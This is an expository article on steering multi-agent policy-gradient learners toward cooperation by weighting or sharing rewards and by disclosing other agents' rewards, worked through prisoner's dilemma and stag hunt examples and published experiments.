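# Changing Rewards and Reward Disclosure to Steer Multi-Agent Policy-Gradient Learning

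## Policy gradients, social dilemmas and what agents can know about rewards

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several agents learn by trial and error in one environment. Each agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward later. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) lists warehouse robots, autonomous cars and automated traders among the applications. In such settings, each agent's reward depends partly on what the others do, so the agents may end up helping or obstructing one another.

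A designer who wants agents to cooperate or compete can change the reward that each agent maximises. The designer can also change what an agent, or the algorithm that trains it, can access about the other agents' rewards. These two changes are easy to confuse because both can be described as "taking the other agent's reward into account", but they affect learning differently. Which changes are needed depends on how the agents learn. The agents considered here learn by policy gradients, methods that adjust a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward.

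### Stochastic games and the policy-gradient update

The usual model of a shared environment is the stochastic game, often called a Markov game. It has a set of agents, a set of states, and a set of actions for each agent. A transition rule gives the probability of the next state from the current state and all the agents' actions, and each agent has its own reward function, which also depends on all the agents' actions. *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023) sorts these games by how the reward functions relate. In a cooperative game all agents share one function, in a competitive game the rewards sum to zero, and in a mixed-motive game each agent has its own reward and the agents have reasons both to work together and to clash.

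A policy is a rule with adjustable parameters, often the weights of a neural network, that turns what an agent observes into a probability for each action. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$ per step. The expected return averages this over all the chance in the policies and the environment. A policy-gradient learner then repeats one step:

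$$\theta_i \leftarrow \theta_i + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}\big[\,G_i\,\nabla_{\theta_i}\log \pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid o_i)\,\big]$$

Here $\theta_i$ is agent $i$'s parameters, $\alpha$ is the step size, $\pi_{\theta_i}(a_i \mid o_i)$ is the probability that its policy gives to action $a_i$ after observation $o_i$, and $G_i$ is the return that followed the action. The gradient of the log-probability points toward parameters that make the action more likely. Multiplying by $G_i$ scales the update, so a high return raises the action's probability more than a low one, and a negative return lowers it. The simplest version, REINFORCE, uses the return from sampled play. These returns are noisy, and Wong, Bäck and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, give the large variance of the gradient estimates as the main limitation of policy-gradient methods. Actor-critic methods therefore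 replace the sampled return with a learned estimate of value, called the critic, and use it to update the policy, called the actor.

The reward enters this formula only through $G_i$, the number that scales the step. The policy does not take the reward as an input, so an agent trained on a reward can act without receiving it after training.

An independent learner applies the formula to its own reward and treats the other agents as part of the environment. This is the natural baseline, but the other agents are learning too, so each learner's environment keeps changing. The noise in the gradient estimates also grows with the number of agents. In *Multi-Agent Actor-Critic for Mixed Cooperative-Competitive Environments*, Lowe, Wu and colleagues (2017) analyse a coordination game with two actions per agent, in which the chance that a one-sample gradient estimate points the right way halves with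 each added agent. Independent learners can also fail for a reason unrelated to noise, as a two-by-two game shows.

### The prisoner's dilemma as running example

A social dilemma is a game in which each agent gains by acting selfishly, or risks exploitation if it does not, though all do better if all cooperate. The prisoner's dilemma is the standard case. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect, without seeing the other's choice, and receive these rewards (agent 1's first):

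| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

The game is a prisoner's dilemma because defecting against a cooperator (4) beats mutual cooperation (3), which beats mutual defection (1), which beats being the lone cooperator (0). Social welfare, the sum of the agents' original rewards, is 6 when both cooperate and 2 when both defect.

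Let $p$ be the probability that agent 1 cooperates and $q$ the probability that agent 2 does. Weighting the four outcomes by their probabilities gives agent 1 an expected reward of

$$3pq + 0\cdot p(1-q) + 4(1-p)q + 1\cdot(1-p)(1-q) = 1 - p + 3q,$$

and by symmetry agent 2 expects $1 - q + 3p$. In this form the game is easy to read. Cooperating costs the agent that does it 1 and hands the other agent 3.

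The gradient of agent 1's expected reward with respect to $p$ is $-1$ wherever the agents start and whatever agent 2 does, because $q$ drops out. Suppose both agents begin at 0.9 and adjust their probabilities directly with a step size of 0.1. After nine steps both are at zero. Each of agent 1's steps raised its expected reward by 0.1, but each of agent 2's steps lowered it by 0.3, so agent 1's expected reward fell from 2.8 to 1 even though it followed its own gradient at every step. Practical policies store a parameter that a squashing function maps to a value of $p$ between 0 and 1. This multiplies the slope by $p(1-p)$, which slows the descent near 0 and 1 but never changes the slope's sign.

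Singh, Kearns and Mansour (2013), in *Nash Convergence of Gradient Dynamics in General-Sum Games*, give the gradient for any two-agent, two-action game. If agent 1's rewards are $r_{11}$ (both take action 1), $r_{12}$ (only agent 1 does), $r_{21}$ (only agent 2 does) and $r_{22}$ (neither does), then its gradient is $uq - (r_{22} - r_{12})$, with $u = (r_{11} + r_{22}) - (r_{21} + r_{12})$. In the running example, $u$ is zero and $r_{22} - r_{12}$ is 1, so the gradient is always $-1$. A constant gradient moves each agent to one end of its range, so the pair ends up in a corner of the square of possible $(p, q)$, which in this example is mutual defection.

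This holds for whole populations too. In *The Dynamics of Policy Gradient in Social Dilemmas with Partner Selection*, Russell, Leung and Turrini (2026) define the prisoner's dilemma by a benefit $b$ and a cost $c$, which are $b = 3$ and $c = 1$ in the running example. They prove that when partners always stay together, or always separate after a round, the average dynamics lead to pure defection from any initial distribution of policies. They also study a rule that keeps a pair together only if both cooperated. Over a two-round episode under this rule, the return to cooperating minus the return to defecting is $b$ times the variance of cooperation rates in the population, minus $2c$. The variance of a probability cannot exceed one quarter, so in the running example this difference is at most $-1.25$, and defecting has the higher return over two rounds. Longer episodes make it easier for cooperating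 to have the higher return.

Those policies do not depend on the partner's past moves. If the game repeats and agents can condition on earlier moves, cooperation may be in each agent's own interest, and the proof no longer applies. In practice, independent learners still tend to defect. In *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017) trained pairs of such learners whose policies could react to both agents' previous moves. Each agent received $-1$ for mutual cooperation and $-2$ for mutual defection. Over 50 training runs, the average reward was $-1.98$ a step, almost exactly what the agents would get by always defecting.

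*Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) gives an exact condition under which the gradient favours cooperation between agents that react only to their partner's last move. Let $r$ be the partner's degree of reciprocity, which is its probability of cooperating after the agent cooperates minus its probability of cooperating after the agent defects. The agent's gradient favours cooperation when $r$ exceeds $c/b$, which is one third in the running example, and defection when $r$ is below it. A partner that ignores past moves has $r = 0$, which is the one-shot case.

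Whether a population of selfish learners keeps its reciprocity above the threshold depends on their learning rates. In Wolfe and Plotkin's simulations of 2,500 agents (with $c/b = 1/2$), a common learning rate of 0.2 led to unconditional defection. Rates spread between 0.01 and 0.39 led to generous tit-for-tat, a strategy that returns cooperation and forgives some defections, because the slow learners had not yet lost their reciprocity when it began to matter. So although mutual defection is proven for memoryless policies, it is only a strong tendency when agents can remember.

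### The stag hunt

In some social dilemmas, such as the stag hunt, agents have no incentive to exploit each other. Two hunters each choose between hunting a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. Suppose each hunter gets a reward of 2 if both hunt the stag, 1 for hunting a hare whatever the other does, and −2 for hunting the stag alone. Neither gains by deserting a partner who is hunting the stag, but each risks a loss by hunting it, because the partner might not join in.

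If $p$ and $q$ are now the probabilities that agents 1 and 2 hunt the stag, the formula of Singh and colleagues gives agent 1 a gradient of $4q - 3$. This gradient depends on the partner. It is positive when $q$ is above three quarters and negative when $q$ is below. Two agents that start at even odds both learn to hunt hares. Working through the dynamics for small, equal steps shows that the pair reaches the joint hunt only if $p + q$ starts above 1.5, which is true of one eighth of all possible starting points. Both outcomes are Nash equilibria, pairs of policies from which neither agent gains by changing alone. Singh and colleagues prove that the average payoffs of two gradient learners in any such game approach those of some Nash equilibrium, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it is the better one.

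In the stag hunt, anything that makes agent 2 more likely to hunt the stag can reverse agent 1's gradient, even if the designer leaves the rewards unchanged. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, nothing about agent 2 can reverse it, because $q$ does not appear in the gradient.

### Levels of disclosure

Reward disclosure means giving an agent, or its training algorithm, information about another agent's reward. It comes in degrees, and it helps to place them among the other things an agent might have access to:

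| What agent 1 has | In the running example |
|---|---|
| Its own reward only | The numbers 3, 0, 4 or 1, as they arrive |
| Others' actions | Whether agent 2 cooperated, and over many rounds an estimate of $q$ |
| Others' realised rewards | That agent 2 received 4 when agent 1 received 0 |
| Others' reward functions | The whole rule $1 - q + 3p$, including outcomes that never occurred |
| Others' policies and learning rules | The value of $q$, and the step by which agent 2 will change it |

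Neighbouring levels sometimes provide the same information. In the running example, agent 1's own reward already reveals agent 2's action, because each of the four possible rewards corresponds to one outcome. It would not in a large environment where agents have only partial views. The difference between realised rewards and reward functions matters because only the functions cover outcomes that have not occurred. If two agents have settled into defection, they keep receiving rewards of 1, and nothing in that record shows that mutual cooperation would have given agent 2 a 3.

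Game theory and machine learning usually make opposite assumptions about what agents know about rewards. In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues note that game theorists usually assume complete knowledge, meaning that every agent knows every reward function and can, for instance, work out another agent's best response. Researchers in multi-agent learning usually assume that an agent knows no reward function, not even its own, and only experiences rewards as it receives them. The textbook justifies the second assumption by noting that, for most real applications, nobody can write down accurate reward and transition functions, and the best available substitute is a simulator that produces samples.

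The same textbook draws two further distinctions. Knowledge may be symmetric, with all agents informed, or asymmetric, with only some informed, and agents may or may not be aware of what the others know. Rewards are common knowledge when everyone knows them, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on without end. Full reciprocal disclosure requires somewhat less. Each agent must know every other agent's current reward function, including any modification by the designer, and know that the others know its own.

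Disclosing a reward changes learning only if the learning process uses it, so disclosure by itself does nothing for plain gradient learners. Singh and colleagues assume full information, meaning that both agents know both reward tables and see each other's current probabilities. Yet the formula for agent 1's gradient contains only agent 1's own rewards and agent 2's probability $q$, not agent 2's rewards. In the running example, the fully informed pair therefore moves to mutual defection at the same speed as an uninformed one.

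### Four ways in for another agent's reward

The most direct way for the designer to steer learning is to replace agent 1's training reward with a modified one, such as its original reward plus a weight $w$ times agent 2's. This changes $G_1$ in the update, and therefore the gradient. A large enough positive weight turns the $-1$ in the running example into a push toward cooperation.

Another is the critic during centralised training, when the algorithm may use all agents' information even though each agent later acts only on its own observations. The classic example is MADDPG (multi-agent deep deterministic policy gradient), which Lowe and colleagues introduced in 2017. Each agent has an actor that receives only that agent's observations, and a critic $Q_i(\mathbf{x}, a_1, \dots, a_N)$ that receives the actions of all $N$ agents together with state information $\mathbf{x}$, in the simplest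 case everyone's observations. Given all the actions, the environment's dynamics don't depend on the other agents' policies, so learning is more stable as those policies change. After training, the designer discards the critics and deploys the actors.

MADDPG greatly improved coordination in one task where a speaker and a listener share a goal. The speaker sees which of three landmarks is the target, and the listener, who does not, has to go there. After 25,000 episodes, the MADDPG listener reached the target 84.0% of the time, against 32.0% for DDPG, the single-agent method that MADDPG extends, and 13.6% for REINFORCE. The critics needed the other agents' policies during training, but Lowe and colleagues got the same success rate in this task when each agent estimated those policies from observed behaviour. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024)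 describes MADDPG as no longer widely used, since newer methods often perform better, while the centralised critic has spread through the field.

A centralised critic uses a lot of information, but it does not make agents pursue the group's welfare. MADDPG trains agent $i$'s critic to predict agent $i$'s own reward, which is why Lowe and colleagues could give every agent a separate critic and handle agents with conflicting goals. In the running example, agent 1's critic would learn the values 3, 0, 4 and 1 for the four pairs of actions. Defecting beats cooperating by 4 to 3 against a cooperator and by 1 to 0 against a defector. The gradient still averages $-1$ but is less noisy, so the agents should learn to defect more reliably. (None of the tasks in the MADDPG experiments was a prisoner's dilemma. They either pitted teams with a common goal against adversaries or had no adversary.) *Dynamic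 Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) argues that in actor-critic methods generally, including those with centralised critics, each agent still optimises its own return, which in a social dilemma is out of line with social welfare.

A critic reflects another agent's interests only if the designer builds that agent's reward, or a substitute for it, into the critic. *Cooperation Without Shared Rewards via Reciprocal Q-Augmentation* (2026) uses the agent's own value estimate, with the two agents' roles swapped, as the substitute, so its method needs no access to the other agent's reward.

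The designer can also include another agent's reward, or a description of it, in an agent's observations. This is disclosure in the everyday sense, since the policy can act on the information. It widens the set of policies that agent 1 can learn without changing its objective. Suppose agent 1 sees a signal about agent 2's reward before each one-shot round and has a separate probability of cooperating for each signal. The gradient for each probability is minus the chance of seeing that signal, so agent 1 learns to defect after every signal. In the stag hunt, the same signal could help agent 1 a lot if it distinguishes partners that will hunt the stag from those that will not.

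The remaining option is to change the update rule. LOLA, from Foerster and colleagues, adds a term to agent 1's update that accounts for the effect of its current policy on agent 2's next learning step. This term contains derivatives of agent 2's expected return. In the one-shot running example the term is zero, because agent 2's gradient is $-1$ whatever agent 1 does, so any benefit has to come from repeated play.

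Only one of these four, the observations, gives the acting agent any information. Agent 1 can train on a reward that is half agent 2's without receiving any information about it, because training changes the parameters and the finished policy still maps observations to actions. Du and colleagues describe a setting that goes further, in which the agents pursue the average of everyone's rewards while each reward function may stay confidential to its owner. Agents can also receive information without a change of objective, as the fully informed defectors of Singh and colleagues do. Likewise, if the designer modifies agent 1's reward and nobody discloses the change, agent 2 can learn about it only from agent 1's moves, if it sees them at all.

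## Weighting other agents' rewards to produce cooperation

A designer who wants two learners to cooperate can add part of each one's reward to the other's. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the original rewards, agent 1 trains on

$$r_1' = r_1 + w\,r_2$$

and agent 2 trains on $r_2 + w\,r_1$. The weight $w$ has to be large enough to reverse the gradient that leads to defection. A much larger weight causes problems of its own, so it is worth working out where the threshold lies.

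### The threshold in the prisoner's dilemma

In the running example, agent 1's modified reward is, on average,

$$(1 - p + 3q) + w(1 - q + 3p) = (1 + w) + (3w - 1)\,p + (3 - w)\,q.$$

The gradient with respect to $p$ is $3w - 1$. With $w = 0$ this is the $-1$ of the selfish learner. Once $w$ exceeds one third it is positive, and because $q$ does not appear in it, agent 1 learns to cooperate whatever agent 2 does. With $w = 1/2$, for instance, agent 1 trains on these numbers:

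| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 cooperates | 4.5 | 2 |
| Agent 1 defects | 4 | 1.5 |

Cooperating is now better by 0.5 in both columns.

The threshold is one third because cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 3. In general, $w$ has to exceed the cost divided by the benefit. Wolfe and Plotkin's condition for reciprocity in the repeated game contains the same ratio for a similar reason, which is that part of the benefit an agent gives has to come back to it. In the repeated game it comes back through the partner's next move, and here it comes back through the training reward.

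Many papers write the modified reward as $(1-a)\,r_1 + a\,r_2$ instead. The gradient is then $-(1-a) + 3a = 4a - 1$, so the threshold is $a = 1/4$. The two weights are related by $a = w/(1+w)$, so equal weighting is $w = 1$ or $a = 1/2$. Both forms favour the same policies, but rewards in the $a$ form are smaller by a factor of $1 + w$, so training is slower at the same step size.

In other games, an agent's loss from cooperating and the other agent's gain depend on what the other agent does. The designer then has to compute the ratio of loss to gain for each of the other agent's actions and use the largest. Suppose that in the game of Chicken each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator gets 1. Cooperating is already the better choice against a defector, but against a cooperator it lowers the agent's own reward by 1 and raises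 the other's by 2, so $w$ has to exceed one half.

A weight just above the threshold produces cooperation in principle, but learning is slow. Starting from $p = 0.1$ with a step size of 0.1, agent 1 needs 45 steps to reach full cooperation at $w = 0.4$ and only 5 at $w = 1$. There is good reason not to go above 1, because an agent can then learn to give up more reward than the other gains. At weights up to 1, an agent gives up its own reward only if the other gains more than it loses, so its sacrifices always raise social welfare.

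All of this requires little disclosure, because the training code needs the other agent's realised reward after each round but not its reward function.

### Changing only one agent

Suppose the designer controls agent 1 alone and gives it a weight of one half. Agent 1's gradient is now $+0.5$ and agent 2's is still $-1$, so agent 1 ends up always cooperating and agent 2 always defecting. In terms of the original rewards, agent 1 gets 0 and agent 2 gets 4. Social welfare is double the 2 of mutual defection, but only agent 2 gains, and agent 1 is worse off. Giving agent 1 a larger weight doesn't make agent 2 cooperate, because $p$ does not appear in agent 2's gradient.

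The training curve would not show the problem, because agent 1's modified reward in this outcome is 2, which is higher than the 1.5 it would get by defecting too. A designer who uses weights therefore has to log the original rewards separately.

The stag hunt is different. With the same payoffs as before (2 each for a joint hunt, 1 for foraging, −2 for hunting alone), a selfish agent should hunt only if its partner hunts with a probability above 0.75. Under equal weighting the agent trains on the average of the two rewards. That average is 2 for a joint hunt, 1 if both forage, and −0.5 if one hunts alone, whichever of them it is. Hunting is better when

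$$2q - 0.5(1-q) > -0.5q + 1\cdot(1-q),$$

which means when $q$ is above 0.375. The required probability has halved because foraging while the partner hunts now carries part of the partner's loss. For other weights it is $0.75(1-a)$.

If only agent 1 uses equal weighting, agent 2's gradient is still $4p - 3$. Because this gradient depends on $p$, agent 2 learns to hunt out of self-interest if agent 1 learns to hunt more than three quarters of the time. With small, equal steps and rewards in the $a$ form, the pair reaches the joint hunt when $p + q$ starts above 1.125. This covers 38% of all starting points, compared with 12.5% when both agents are selfish and 72% when both use equal weighting. When the pair reaches the joint hunt, agent 1's original reward is 2 instead of 1, so the change benefits even a designer who cares only about agent 1's own reward.

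### The result of Peysakhovich and Lerer

Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, prove a more general version of this. They call a game a generalised stag hunt if $h > f \ge m > g$, where $h$ is the reward from a joint hunt, $f$ from foraging while the partner hunts, $m$ from foraging when both forage, and $g$ from hunting alone. Each agent estimates how likely its partner is to hunt, plays the best response to that estimate, and adjusts the estimate toward what the partner does. The agents settle on hunting if both estimates start above the critical probability, and on foraging if both start below it. Otherwise the outcome depends on the details of the learning rule.

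The theorem shows that the set of starting estimates that lead to the joint hunt grows as either agent's $a$ grows. It also shows that there is a level $\bar a \in (0, 1]$ such that if *either* agent reaches it, the joint hunt is the only outcome that attracts the pair from the interior. A corollary extends this to symmetric games with more actions, as long as all pure equilibria are symmetric and every pair of actions forms a generalised stag hunt. The argument depends on both agents ranking the equilibria in the same order, so that when one moves toward the better equilibrium, the other follows, whereas a prisoner's dilemma has no better equilibrium to move toward.

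For the agent to hunt even when it is sure that its partner will forage, $a$ has to exceed $(m-g)/(f-g)$. In this example $f$ and $m$ are both 1, so the threshold is 1 and only a completely selfless agent is guaranteed to hunt. This is why equal weighting raised the share of good starting points only to 38%. The threshold would be one third if an agent earned a reward of 3 for foraging while its partner hunts, 1 when both forage, and 0 for hunting alone.

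The theorem is about learners that hold beliefs, so Peysakhovich and Lerer tested policy gradients experimentally. They trained pairs of agents on the matrix game with the same rewards of 2 and 1, random starting policies, and a range of penalties for hunting alone. Selfish pairs did poorly as the penalty grew. Making one agent weigh both agents' rewards equally helped almost as much as changing both agents, and the gap was smaller than the one between 38% and 72% above. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that the size of the improvement depends on the learning rule and the payoffs.

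They then moved to two-player games in which convolutional networks learned from pixels:

- In one grid game, plants were worth 1 point and a stag was worth 5 to each agent if both stepped on it together. An agent that met the stag alone lost points.
- In another, a young plant gave 1 point to whoever picked it, while a mature plant gave 2 points to *both* agents, so the agents had to wait and trust each other to wait.
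- In an escalation game, the agents earned a point each for every step they took together along a path. If one left the path, the other paid a penalty that grew with the length of the streak. A version of Atari Pong had the same structure, with both players earning a point for each hit.

In all four, coordination generally fell as risk increased and rose when agents gave weight to their partner's reward. But the benefit of changing only one agent's reward varied. It helped in the plant-waiting game, where random policies often pick up mature plants by accident, so if one agent waits, the other easily learns to wait too. It did little in the stag game, where the stag moves toward the nearest agent. Early in training, that agent keeps running into the stag without its partner and learns to avoid it, whether or not the agent is prosocial. In a variant where the stag ran away, the agents never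 learned to hunt at all, because random exploration hardly ever put both of them on the stag at once, and policy-gradient learners have to come across an outcome before weighting can help them learn to pursue it.

### Groups larger than two

One prosocial agent has more influence when it accounts for more of the other agents' interactions. Peysakhovich and Lerer trained groups of five agents on the stag hunt, with each agent choosing one action to play against all its neighbours. In a star network, where four agents each interact only with the central one, making the central agent prosocial greatly raised the chance that all five hunted. In a fully connected group, making one agent prosocial had little effect.

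This follows from the threshold of 0.75. On the star, the outer agents interact only with the central agent, so if it always hunts, hunting is clearly best for them. In the fully connected group, each agent faces four others. If one of those always hunts, the other three must still hunt with a probability of at least two thirds for hunting to be best, which is only slightly lower than the original three quarters.

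In the weak-link game, five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5 and receive a multiple of the *lowest* effort in the group, minus their own effort. The agents coordinated poorly on the best outcome even though all of them had a prosocial reward and a high multiplier made cooperation valuable. The payoff rule suggests an explanation. If everyone is at effort 2 and one agent moves to 3, the lowest effort is still 2, so that agent's payoff falls and the others' payoffs don't change. Weighting others' rewards discourages an agent from lowering the minimum, but it gives no agent a reason to raise its effort alone.

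Peysakhovich and Lerer also caution that if an agent's actions only weakly influence the others' rewards, adding those rewards mostly adds noise to the gradient and slows learning. They also note that the method assumes partners are still learning. If a partner never adapts when the agent hunts with it, the agent would do better to play selfishly.

### The smallest weight that works

A designer can add the other agent's reward to an agent's training reward without anyone giving up actual reward. When agents have separate owners, each owner may care only about what their own agent earns, so someone has to give up actual reward to change the incentives. Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, therefore look for the smallest amount that agents need to transfer. In the basic version, which they call reward exchange, every agent signs a contract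 to keep a proportion $s$ of its future rewards and split the rest equally among the others. The *self-interest level* of a game is the largest $s$ at which cooperating is still an agent's best choice whatever the others do.

For two agents, this gives the same modified rewards as the $a$ form, with $s = 1 - a$. The running example has a self-interest level of three quarters. Both agents cooperate if they both keep less than that share of their own rewards, and defect if they both keep more. Repeating the game a fixed, known number of times doesn't change this level for rational players, by backward induction from the last round.

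When only one agent makes the change, a weight leads that agent to cooperate, while a transfer changes the incentives of the agent that receives it. Suppose agent 1 transfers 40% of its reward to agent 2, and agent 2 transfers nothing. Agent 2's gradient becomes $-1 + 0.4 \cdot 3 = 0.2$, so agent 2 learns to cooperate while agent 1 continues to defect. After the transfer, agent 1 has 2.4 and agent 2 has 1.6, so both are better off than under mutual defection. Unlike a weight, a transfer also requires a currency that all agents value equally and some way to enforce the contract.

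The self-interest level falls as the number of agents grows. Suppose there are $n$ agents, and an agent that cooperates still lowers its own reward by 1 and gives the others a total of 3, now split equally among them. The level is then $3/(n+2)$, which is 0.6 for three agents and 0.25 for ten. The required $w$ stays the same, since each agent still has to count each other agent's reward at one third of its own. The share it keeps shrinks because there are more agents to count, not because it has to care more about each of them.

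Willis and colleagues show that knowing who affects whom can greatly reduce the reward sharing needed for cooperation. In one example, each agent's cooperation benefits only the next agent in a circle. If every agent shares equally with all the others, three agents can keep at most 0.6 of their rewards. If each instead gives a quarter of its rewards to the one agent whose action affects it, all can keep 0.75, however large the circle is. They compute these transfers with a linear program that needs a constraint for every combination of the other agents' actions, so the computation time roughly triples with each added agent, reaching about 86 seconds for 17 agents.

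Equal sharing can also fail outright. In one three-agent game, social welfare is highest when two agents cooperate and one defects, but no symmetric rule can determine which agent should defect. An unequal arrangement can, but only if the agents first agree on who takes which role. In this game, they could then keep as little as three elevenths of their own rewards. Similarly, if the best outcome calls for different roles and a designer sets a single $w$ for everyone, this removes the conflict of interest, but the agents still have to coordinate on who takes which role.

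### Estimating the threshold by training

These calculations need a payoff table, which a simulated environment doesn't come with. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) instead estimates the threshold by training agents with PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a widely used policy-gradient method) on three environments from Melting Pot, a suite of multi-agent test games. Each agent has its own policy, which trains alone in the environment at first and then with more agents until the group is complete. By then the policies have learned to be selfish, if selfishness earns more reward. The designer then raises the weight on other agents' rewards in stages to find the point where social welfare recovers. Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder, because the agents have to escape a bad outcome rather than just avoid it.

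The estimate is the smallest weight at which welfare is not statistically worse than the best value measured, over five runs per environment:

| Environment | The dilemma | Threshold for $w$ | Share of own reward kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commons Harvest, 7 agents | Apples stop growing back if agents strip a patch | between 1/3 and 0.4 | 0.29 to 0.33 |
| Clean Up, 7 agents | Apples grow only if someone cleans the river | between 0.4 and 0.5 | 0.25 to 0.29 |
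| Externality Mushrooms, 5 agents | None, as it turned out | no weight helped | not applicable |

In Commons Harvest, average total reward rose abruptly, from 295 at a weight of one third to 540 at 0.4. In Clean Up it rose more gradually, from 4,173 at 0.4 to 4,613 at 0.5. The Clean Up difference has a p-value of 0.06 and counts as significant only because Willis and colleagues set their cut-off at 0.1. With the more usual 0.05, the estimated threshold would have been one stage lower. Recordings of Clean Up show that before the change in reward, three agents cleaned the river at the start of an episode and left as soon as apples appeared. Afterwards, one of them cleaned full-time, picked no apples and got its reward from its share of the others' harvest.

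Selfish agents can do badly without facing a social dilemma, so poor results alone don't justify weighting others' rewards. In the mushroom environment, the mushrooms that benefit everyone also spread when an agent eats them, so eating them was in each agent's own long-run interest. Selfish agents trained with PPO failed to discover this because the payoff arrives many steps later. Agents that had started in small groups did learn it, and adding others' rewards then made their performance slightly worse. To distinguish a social dilemma from a learning failure, Willis and colleagues mix cooperative and defecting policies in different numbers and measure what each kind earns. There is a conflict of interest for a weight to fix only if a defector earns more than a cooperator would in its place.

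Their follow-up runs also give some evidence against setting $w = 1$. When they trained agents that had never met other agents, the estimated threshold weight gave higher welfare than $w = 1$ in both real dilemmas. They suggest credit assignment as the reason. Du and colleagues explain that if one agent does something useful while another does something unhelpful, the agents cannot tell from a single shared reward which of them earned it. Some agents may then learn to do nothing while the others work. A smaller weight makes an agent's own contribution stand out more in its reward.

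Even with the best weight, the seven agents in Commons Harvest collected less in total than one agent did alone. They would all have earned more if only one had harvested and the seven had shared its reward.

### Adding fairness to the reward

A weighted sum does not account for how equally rewards are split. With $w = 1$, rewards of 0 and 4 give the same total as 2 and 2. Researchers have tried two ways to add a preference for equal outcomes.

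The older one is inequity aversion, which comes from behavioural economics. The agent's reward falls by $\beta$ times the amount it is ahead of the other agent, or by $\delta$ times the amount it is behind. In the running example, defecting against a cooperator now yields $4 - 4\beta$ instead of 4, so cooperating with a cooperator is better once $\beta$ exceeds one quarter. Against a defector, cooperating yields $-4\delta$ and defecting yields 1, so the agent still defects. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into something like a stag hunt. With $\beta = 1/2$ and $\delta = 0$, the agent learns to cooperate if its partner cooperates more than half the time. A selfish partner would drive it to defect, and it would then get 1 instead of the 0 that an unconditional cooperator gets.

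Disliking being behind ($\delta$ alone) leaves defection the better choice in both columns, so it can help only if the game offers some other action, such as punishment. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) found results that fit this in larger environments. Agents that disliked being ahead sustained cooperation without punishing anyone, but the group needed enough of them. Agents that disliked being behind could bring about cooperation even in small numbers, because they punished defectors at the time of the offence. Disliking being ahead worked better when agents had to provide a public good, while disliking being behind worked better when they had to avoid exhausting a common resource. When Hughes and colleagues delayed the extra reward, its benefit disappeared.

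Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine a weight with a preference for equality in one formula. With the weight $a$ on the other agent's reward, it is

$$u = \big((1-a)\,r_1^{\rho} + a\,r_2^{\rho}\big)^{1/\rho}.$$

At $\rho = 1$ the formula is the ordinary weighted sum. As $\rho$ falls, the smaller of the two rewards counts for more, until only the minimum matters. The formula is applied to whole returns instead of single rewards, since two agents may do equally well over an episode without being rewarded at the same moment.

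The main setting was $a = 0.7$ and $\rho = 0.2$. In the running example, this gives agent 1 a value of 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection, 0.67 for cooperating alone and 0.01 for defecting alone. With $a = 0.7$ but no fairness term, agent 1 would cooperate even with a partner that always defects, because cooperating is worth 2.8 and defecting 1. With the fairness term, it defects against such a partner but cooperates once its partner cooperates about 10% of the time. The fairness term therefore gives some protection against exploitation, while a large $a$ keeps the threshold for cooperating low.

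Wei and colleagues trained pairs of agents on a version of the river-cleaning game in which cleaning fails half the time. With the new reward, both agents cleaned in nine of ten runs. Under equal weighting, every run ended with one agent cleaning and the other benefiting without cleaning. Under inequity aversion, both agents cleaned in two runs. Total reward per step was 0.31 with the new reward, compared with 0.18 for equal weighting, 0.14 for inequity aversion and 0.12 for selfish agents. The new reward also did better than equal weighting in an apple-harvesting game (0.72 against 0.58), but this comparison used a single random seed.

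The main comparison changes the weight and the fairness term together, so it can't show which one caused the difference. In a separate set of runs, holding $a$ at 0.7 and lowering $\rho$ made the agents share the cleaning and the rewards more evenly, without a significant change in the total amount of cleaning. Raising $a$ increased the total, though at extreme values the cleaning again fell to one agent. In the harvesting game, fairness made little difference. The agents in each group had identical preferences, so the experiments didn't test the protection against a selfish partner, which follows from the formula.

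In a large group, both fairness methods need more disclosure than simple weighting does. A weighted sum can be computed from the group's total reward, but comparing agents requires each individual's reward. Wei and colleagues' method needs every agent's complete return, which is available only after the episode ends.

### Changing the reward temporarily

A designer may want to modify the rewards only temporarily, so that the agents end up cooperating under the original ones. In the stag hunt, the designer can do this by setting $w$ back to zero once both agents hunt more than three quarters of the time. Each agent's own gradient will then keep it hunting.

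Tang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization*, build a method on this idea that doesn't require the designer to know which modification will work:

1. Draw a number of random reward functions. In practice these keep the same ingredients as the original (points for each kind of event, for instance) and change how much each one counts.
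2. Train a fresh pair of agents on each by policy gradient.
3. Score every trained pair on the *original* game and pick the best.
4. Train that pair further on the original game. If the method uses a critic, retrain the critic first, because its value estimates belong to the wrong rewards.

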